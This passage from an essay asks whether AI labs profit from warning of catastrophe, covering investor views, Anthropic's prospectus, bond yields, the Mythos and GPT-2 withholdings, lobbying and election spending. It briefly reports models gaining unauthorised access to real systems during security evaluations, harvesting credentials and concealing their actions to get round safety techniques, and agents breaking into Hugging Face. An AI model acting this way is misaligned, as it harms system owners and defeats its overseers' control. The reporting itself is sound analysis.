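If alarm makes money, it should interest investors, or at least not frighten them. On 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon's post, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* quoted analysts who cover these companies. Asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, Naveen Sarma of S&P said "No". Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence went further, saying of the attention, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". A roadshow is the tour on which a company courts buyers for its IPO, its first sale of shares to the public.

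The article also describes a way of selling AI that is more specific than general excitement. If AI is dangerous, companies and governments must buy AI to defend themselves, so a finance director can no longer postpone the spending. This works best for dangers such as hacking, where a customer can buy protection. It works badly for extinction, because a company can't buy protection from it. Axios drily describes existential risk as "hard to hedge".

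Others quoted in the same article expected alarm to cost money. The investor Paul Kedrosky said opinions were "all over the map", and that some investors feared the White House would respond by taking a stake in the company and diluting theirs. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, worried much more about an ordinary operational failure, like the faulty update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value. A handful of interviews can show that the alarm did not cause a panic, but not that it raised the price of anything.

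Anthropic then had to put the warning into a legal document. Its prospectus, made public on 26 October, states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

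A warning of extinction in a prospectus is only limited evidence of sincerity. The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by talking about existential risk, because doing so set it apart from competitors, and that a filing signed by its directors would be a different matter. That is a good point, but securities law punishes a company much more readily for leaving out a serious risk than for including a remote one, so lawyers include even remote risks. The warning therefore protects the company if things go wrong, with little downside otherwise.

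The more telling passages in the filing describe specific incidents and risks that are not an obvious selling point to a bank that wants its data kept safe. Mills reports that, according to the filing, four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also warns that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing, and that no single insurer may be able to cover a catastrophic accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

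The founders make the sales pitch in their letter at the front of the prospectus, where they attribute danger and promise to the same power and write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents its share sale as a step towards reducing the risks it describes. Yet Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its safety views could harm its business by bringing "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company had already fallen out with the Pentagon, but over surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than talk of extinction.

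### What the bond market can show

A more systematic study looks at government bonds. A US Treasury bond pays the same amount whichever AI company wins, so changes in its price are evidence of how people value future money. People have little reason to save if they expect to be dead in ten years, or if they expect to be far richer. If either belief spreads, people save less and governments must pay higher interest to borrow.

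Let *r* be the yearly interest rate that investors would accept if there were no risk of extinction, and *p* the yearly probability of extinction. To be equally well off on average, investors who face that risk need a rate *r′* such that (1 − *p*)(1 + *r′*) = 1 + *r*, which makes *r′* roughly *r* + *p*. Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent within a decade is about 1 percent a year. If every investor adopted it and nothing else changed, interest rates should rise by about one percentage point.

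*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Bond yields fell around those dates, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and the drop lasted about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

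In the simplest economic model, a fall means that investors either lowered their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include both extinction and abundance so great that money stops mattering. Andrews and Farboodi list other possible explanations for the drop. AI profits may go to wealthy households that save much of their income, or faster progress may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. They conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

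This matters for the sceptics in the last section, because investors in one of the world's largest markets seem to treat new models as news about the whole economy. But it is almost no evidence about whether warnings of doom help sell AI, because the study looks at product releases rather than warnings, and bond prices don't measure the value of the labs themselves. A direct test would track a lab's share price around its warnings, but in September neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares. It is plausible that the companies profit from the alarm, and several people who track the industry's finances for a living think they do, but nobody quoted here has measured it.

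### Who made the idea famous?

If Big Tech were spreading fear of extinction to help its business, the heads of the biggest technology companies should talk about it constantly. In late 2024 Lovely reviewed their statements. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had done very well since ChatGPT appeared. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, had grown in value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion.

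Of the current heads of these firms, only Musk had explicitly said that AI might end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task. Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Amazon's chairman, Jeff Bezos, called that fear "overhyped", and its chief executive wrote to shareholders only about AI's benefits. Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but avoided the question of extinction. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a New Yorker writer that AI was no different from a microwave. Of the others, Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to a warning, saying that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

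These people have the most to gain from AI spending, and they mostly offered reassurance. The survey is strong evidence against the claim that Big Tech as a whole promotes doom, but weaker evidence against a narrower claim about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders did warn about AI. Big companies can also benefit from both sides of a debate. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that Microsoft benefited from arguments for open AI models through one business and from arguments against them through its partner OpenAI. The same reader found a February 2023 interview in which Nadella said runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened, so his record was more mixed than the Wired quotation suggests.

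Lovely also found that the two lab heads best known for their warnings, Altman and Amodei, softened them as their companies grew. In an interview in November 2023, Altman predicted "the best world ever" and said he didn't expect extinction. His essay *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, doesn't mention extinction. A month later Amodei published an essay of about 14,000 words on how AI could make the world much better, partly to shake off his reputation as a doomer. Lovely attributes the change mainly to fear of regulation, but allows that they may have changed their minds. Either way, they talked less about doom just as they needed to raise enormous sums, which is hard to explain if they were using talk of doom to raise money.

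This reversed in 2026. In September Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months AI could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Altman and Musk backed his call for a slower pace, while Zuckerberg instead posted about "a positive and safe" AI future. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus followed only weeks after the essay. A critic can fairly say that the alarm returned when Anthropic had shares to sell.

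But the subject had come up that summer before the executives raised it. The companies' agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the lab employees' letter came out the same month. Coxon also resigned before Amodei's essay came out, and Legum thinks the resignation partly inspired the essay.

The labs do lend authority to talk of extinction. The one-sentence statement of May 2023 made headlines largely because Altman and other heads of labs had signed it, and a philosopher with the same worry would have received much less coverage. In this weaker sense, the critics are right that the industry made the idea famous. Reporters could remedy this by interviewing more people who don't work at the labs.

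### The case of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and declined to sell it to the public. The announcement was more about hacking than extinction. Anthropic thought Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a general release would help attackers. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and software maintainers access first so they could repair their products. Anthropic's leaders also worried about advanced systems escaping human control, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*.

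After its warning, Anthropic raised $65 billion, and on 1 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). About two months after the warning, it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, describing it as a "Mythos-class model" that had been "made safe for general use". Merchant called the campaign the "ne plus ultra" of doom marketing and wondered whether any other campaign had ever brought in so many billions so quickly. Katch, who quotes Merchant in *Capitalist Unrealism*, was reminded of a comedy sketch in which an evil scientist hosts a charity telethon to pay himself not to destroy the Earth.

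Mythos's abilities turned out to be out of the ordinary, which counts against the claim that it was a marketing stunt. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a simulated company network. Mythos completed all 32 steps of the attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. Mozilla reported that one new version of its Firefox browser contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had helped to find.

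But the institute's network had no active defenders, so the test could not show what Mythos would do against a well-guarded target. The security firm AISLE also gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of Anthropic's showcase flaws, and many of them spotted the problems. This suggests that withholding Mythos protected people less than the announcement implied. It doesn't show that the small models were equal to Mythos, because finding the right piece of code in a huge program is a large part of the work.

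By July the general warning no longer depended on Anthropic's word, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Merchant shows that Anthropic's funding came after the publicity, but it is hard to tell whether the warning helped raise the money. Anthropic's business was growing anyway, and even Katch attributes the company's gains partly to users who liked Claude. To show that the warning made a difference, one would need to know how much Anthropic could have raised based on its sales alone.

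Anthropic may also have given up less by holding Mythos back than it seemed. Mills reports that Anthropic admits in its prospectus that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need. A company that is short of chips gives up less by not selling a large and expensive model. The April warning about Mythos was substantially true, and releasing a public version with added safeguards doesn't contradict it. But the warning was also excellent publicity, and Anthropic alone decided when the public was safe enough, while investors were waiting.

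### GPT-2, seven years earlier

OpenAI had tried something similar in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one, citing the danger of fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt, and some objected that withholding the model kept outsiders from checking the work.

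OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and two graduate students built their own copy of the full model that August. OpenAI published the original in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse. This release, too, coincided with fundraising, since OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July.

The critics of 2019 were right about that particular model. But OpenAI had presented the danger as a possibility and the staged release as an experiment, so we shouldn't infer that it was lying. The general worry also had merit, since cheap machine-written text flooded the internet a few years later, once the models were better.

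From the outside, the GPT-2 and Mythos cases look alike. In each, a company announced that its model was too dangerous to release, attracted press coverage and money, and released it within the year. Anyone who remembered GPT-2 had reason to be skeptical about Mythos. But the evidence about the models differed. Mythos had a tally of repaired flaws to support the warning, while little of the harm predicted for GPT-2 had appeared.

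### Sincere and profitable at once

Serazio writes that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". The people giving it need not be hypocrites. Those who believe that AI will transform everything are more likely to found AI companies, accept terrible hours and persuade investors to hand over billions than those who think it is a moderately useful office tool. The industry therefore fills up with people who sincerely believe in AI's enormous power for good or ill, and investors reward them for that belief. Karpf similarly treats the hype as a by-product.

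A profit motive affects how much a warning should count. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. If a lab would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning should leave the estimate at 5 percent, not reduce it to zero. If the lab would be twice as likely to warn when the danger was real, the estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent. People who lose money by speaking have less reason to raise a false alarm, so their warnings should increase the estimate more.

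A company's warning counts against the danger only if companies are more likely to issue it when the danger isn't real than when it is. Someone replying to Newport's essay gave a reason to think so, pointing out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their products posed grave risks and worked hard to conceal it. If businesses normally hide the harm they do, a business that advertises it looks suspicious. But oil companies had an interest in staying silent, because warming the planet didn't help them sell oil. A lab can use the danger of its models as proof of their quality, so it may gain from a warning whether or not the warning is true.

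Neither sincerity nor a profit motive shows whether a warning about AI is true. Coxon and Hubinger can be sincere and still be wrong, as sincere people often are about the future of their own field. Their sincerity shows only that some well-informed people hold the belief. Whether they are right depends on facts about AI, such as what training does to a model's goals and whether anyone can keep control of a system that hacks better than its supervisors.

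## Do the companies that warn of catastrophe gain from regulation?

A company can believe its own warnings and still hope to profit from the laws that follow. Critics who suspect this speak of regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the regulated industry or its largest firms instead of the public. The economist George Stigler made the classic case in 1971, arguing that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors.

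People who distrust AI companies often make two different accusations together. One is that a big company wants strict rules that small rivals cannot afford, and the other is that it wants weak rules that look like oversight and head off something tougher. But a company trying to shut out rivals should lobby to make safety bills stricter, while a company that wants to be left alone should lobby to soften them.

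### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and profiteers can end up supporting the same law. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported it because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted to keep it because it closed their legal competitors for a day each week. The two groups never had to meet, and the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban.

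Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, applied the model to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI suppliers and protected them from start-ups and free software. He thought the bootleggers usually win.

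Andreessen had a real proposal to worry about. A month earlier, Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models, though he added that the rules should spare small companies. A "bootlegger", meaning a company that profits from regulation, should want licensing most, since nobody can compete without a licence. But two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

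On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". About two weeks earlier, California's governor had signed a safety law that Anthropic had endorsed. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

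Yandle's model gives a reason to check who pays for a safety law. It does not show that the Baptists are wrong, because a law that enriches bootleggers may still reduce drinking.

### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose a safety law costs each covered company $10 million a year for lawyers, testing and audits, regardless of size. The table shows this cost as a share of revenue for three invented companies, with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million a year.

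| Company | Yearly revenue | Cost without exemption | Cost with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 50% | 0% |
| Mid-sized company | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Giant | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the start-up spends half its revenue on compliance and probably closes, while the cost to the giant is negligible. Sacks and Andreessen have this mechanism in mind, and it is common in other industries. With the exemption, the start-up pays nothing. The mid-sized company then spends the largest share of its revenue on compliance, 1.7 percent. That is about 80 times the giant's share, but the company can afford it.

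An exemption still leaves some problems. Lawmakers usually measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Computing gets cheaper, so a limit that only the largest companies reach today will catch smaller ones later unless the law also has a revenue test. Sacks has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could burden small companies and independent developers more, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a rule requiring control after release could end open publication even if compliance were cheap.

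Whether safety laws hurt start-ups therefore depends mostly on whom they cover.

### Who backed which bill

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It had no revenue test, so it could have applied to a young company with rich investors and no sales, though not to an ordinary start-up. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down.

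OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked legislators for changes, such as dropping a planned new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. Legislators made many of these changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not quite endorse it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, which was nearly the opposite of Sacks's later objection.

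In Europe, too, the companies didn't act like firms seeking protection. Under the EU's AI Act, also from 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test it for dangers and report serious incidents, whatever its revenue. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately lobbied officials to keep general-purpose systems out of the law's high-risk category while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The young French company Mistral also fought the rules for general-purpose models, which fits Sacks's account better. But when the EU published a voluntary code in 2025 to help companies comply, Mistral signed it, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, which is much larger than Mistral, refused.

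SB 53, which California passed in 2025, prompted Sacks's outburst. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but reserves its heavier duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish their safety plans and risk assessments and report critical incidents to the state. OpenAI did not endorse the law, and asked Newsom to treat companies that had accepted federal or European commitments as already complying.

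In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) praised the exemption for start-ups. It also wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". This quotation strongly supports the critics' case, because a company gains when its rivals have to adopt practices it already follows.

But SB 53 requires so little that the gain must be small. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who favours AI safety laws, points out that Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones safety plan, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he calls the light touch a good thing overall. It also makes SB 53 a poor way to keep competitors out, since a rival can comply with minimal effort.

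Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires yearly audits by outside firms. The bill passed with broad support in the legislature (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he said Congress had failed to pass something similar because many of its members "are captive to special interests". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as part of a push by several states to create a national framework without waiting for the federal government.

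The sharpest split between the labs came in Massachusetts. That month the state senate passed a provision that would require developers of the most capable models to hire independent evaluators every four months to test for catastrophic risks. Anthropic and safety groups such as Encode supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI asked lawmakers to consider yearly audits like those in Illinois and warned against "fragmented oversight" across the country. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that Anthropic employees were giving money to the state's politicians while the rules were under discussion.

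The proposal may never become law. The version the state's House of Representatives passed has no AI provisions, and in early December negotiators from the two chambers were still trying to agree on a text. They have until 5 January, when the session ends and unfinished bills lapse, as Mendelsohn explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

OpenAI and Google have more reason to care about the precedent, and about outsiders inspecting their models more often, than about the price of the evaluations. If one evaluation cost $5 million, three a year instead of one would cost a lab an extra $10 million, which is trivial for companies that take in billions and cannot explain this dispute.

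### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic had asked Congress for rules tougher than any of these laws. Quartz reported that Anthropic's framework would require independent evaluation of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on research and development. The government could block dangerous releases. Existing state laws would remain in force unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as Anthropic's proposal.

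On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

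Safety advocates were furious. They compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the main complaints.

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, and the labs could pay them. Bullock predicted that they would compete to sell the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had warned in July that the Illinois law had the same weakness, because the companies there also pay their auditors.
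- The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that nothing told the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.
- Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, a practice called preemption. But it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. A year earlier, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it had said regulators should be able to update rules as the technology changed.

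Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security and on AI systems that escape containment, but he thinks the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put some of the June proposals into legal language for a few offices that had asked for it. He said its damage thresholds came straight from California law, and that the bar for blocking a model should not be so high that nobody could ever block one. He admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also said that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any AI bill that didn't also limit regulation. This is a real constraint, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had made a similar bargain.

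But a company that expects to bargain usually starts by asking for more than it hopes to get. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that by offering this text as a starting point, Anthropic showed it would be content with a weak law. In December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than intended, and he promised to take part in the lobbying personally. If his account is true, the head of a company that calls AI a threat to humanity did not read the law it was proposing to deal with that threat.

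Anthropic also had its own reason to want a court to check the government's power over it. On 12 June the Trump administration had used export controls to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

The leaked bill's high bar for blocking models would protect Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and every start-up equally. It would keep no competitor out of the market, so the bill is bad evidence for Sacks's charge. It is good evidence for the other kind of capture, though, because the high bar would shield the regulated companies from the regulator.

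### When the leader asks everyone to slow down

A month before the leak, Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown, which Altman and Musk backed. Such a slowdown could help the leading lab more than any audit rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he noted that people had accused his company of regulatory capture for promoting AI rules.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but also points out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. If every lab slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. All of them might also save money, since each lab spends billions on its next model largely because the others do. Competitors who agree to hold back improvements and keep selling their current products can look a lot like a cartel, even if they are trying to prevent a disaster.

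On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

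The subscribers will probably struggle to prove an agreement. American courts generally require evidence that competitors made a deal, and similar public statements are not enough, particularly when the speakers are asking for government action. The subscribers' case would also be stronger if the labs had actually slowed down. But the suit identifies a real problem with voluntary restraint, because the public cannot easily tell a safety pact from a pact to protect profits. A law that set the pace would avoid this problem, since companies would be obeying the government instead of one another.

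### Following the money

In the 2026 US elections, the AI industry's largest political group worked against candidates who supported safety rules, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the industry wanted those rules. The group, Leading the Future, is a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on an election but can't coordinate with candidates.) Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The industry's super PACs wanted a single national framework in place of state laws, and they wanted to defeat lawmakers who pushed for tougher state laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

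Yandle's model fits these donors too. Libertarians who sincerely fear overregulation supply the principle, and investors in AI companies supply the money.

Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026), and by November had given the network's nonprofit arm $40 million in all (Gage, *The AI Factions*, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections, and that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic's money could still help campaigns indirectly, because a group that has one donor's money for advocacy can save other donors' money for campaigns.

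The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, using federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

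Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had spent millions to defeat Bores, but the winner also supported regulation. Public First had spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores.

By autumn the industry's network was struggling. Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that an adviser to Ron Conway, another large donor, said Conway regretted giving anything. Safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The donors included an OpenAI researcher and a cryptocurrency investor who said he was reacting to Leading the Future's early fundraising.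 Besides Public First, the safety side included Guardrails Alliance, which had raised $11.7 million and drew on tech workers and teachers' unions.

In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The most expensive was a Senate race in South Carolina, where its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline." The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills. He took the seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost.

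These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and most Republicans in the closest races lost, whichever AI network had supported them. Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but nearly all of them were Republicans. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races.

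The donations are better evidence of what the donors want. The industry funded both sides, and some OpenAI employees donated to defeat candidates whom the company's president had donated to support.

### Money matters less than control

Judging by this record, the AI industry is not united in wanting safety rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts provision, and the industry's largest political network worked against state regulation. The leaders of some of these companies have asked for regulation in speeches and essays, but their lobbyists have often opposed actual bills.

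Sacks's charge against Anthropic is partly right. Anthropic has promoted state laws more than its competitors have, and it has favoured rules that match what it already does. It could gain from those rules, because customers may trust a company that passes an audit, and because its safety work puts it at less of a disadvantage if competitors have to do the same. But it would gain on OpenAI, Google and xAI. Most of the start-ups that Sacks says he is protecting fall below the thresholds, and Anthropic asked for a revenue or spending test in its own framework.

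This conduct also wouldn't distinguish a cynical company from a sincere one, because a lab that thought safety testing was necessary would do it voluntarily and want its rivals to be required to do it too. Better evidence of sincerity would be a lab that fought for a rule that hurt it more than its competitors, and none of these bills clearly offers an example.

The record best fits the view that these companies support regulation in general but try to weaken specific rules. Altman proposed licences but later rejected advance approval. OpenAI called for regulation while lobbying to narrow the EU's AI Act. Anthropic helped remove a proposed regulator from SB 1047, then gave the bill lukewarm support. In June it asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but by October it was circulating a version of that power that the government would have struggled to use. Some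 of these changes may have been sensible or necessary to win votes, but all of them left the companies with more control over their own products.

The labs can easily afford the lawyers and auditors they need to comply with regulation, although people who warn of regulatory capture usually focus on these costs. The labs have agreed most readily to publish documents and fought hardest over who can stop a release. A lab's endorsement is therefore a weaker guide to a safety bill than the bill's clauses on who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and what a regulator must prove before blocking a model.

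## Does worry about extinction distract from the harms AI does now?

Nearly all the bills in the last section deal with catastrophes. They would do little for a man arrested because facial recognition software misidentified him, or for a teenager whose classmates use an app to make fake nude pictures of her. Many people in AI ethics think such harms get too little attention partly because extinction gets so much.

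Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis. It is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can test it in a way that it can't test the view that present harms matter more. The hypothesis might be true of individuals, who could worry less about biased software after reading about rogue AI. It might also be true of institutions, such as a legislature with time for only one AI bill.

### The pause letter and its critics

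In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in the AI safety field, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and more than 31,000 people signed it. In a footnote, the letter cited the paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that had compared language models to parrots.

The paper's four authors criticised the letter in a reply on 31 March. They agreed with several of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises their position in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. It says that the harms of AI are "real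 and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (quoted in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*). Kapoor and Narayanan objected that a pause would do nothing about careless misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data, as Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking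 on that call* (2023) reported.

The letter was broader than these replies suggest. It raised propaganda and the automation of jobs before mentioning loss of control of civilisation, and it called for outside audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI. But its critics could fairly predict that reporters and officials would remember the "powerful digital minds" and forget proposals such as watermarking.

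Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the fullest popular case that August, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They accused corporate labs of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urged policymakers to rely instead on scholars who study what automated systems do to poor people and to Black and Indigenous families. Bender repeated the charge in May 2026, when she told the BBC that AI companies were saying "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026)).

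The scientific journal Nature endorsed the argument in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared talk of doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand. They argued that such talk encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of technologists dominate the debate. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, replied in the journal article *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He objected that the editors had dismissed leading AI scientists without comparable expertise, and asked why people couldn't care about both kinds of risk.

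### Three harms that are already here

Police have jailed innocent people because of false facial recognition matches. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a program matched his driving licence photo to blurry footage of a shoplifter, and held him for about 30 hours. The city paid him $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone.

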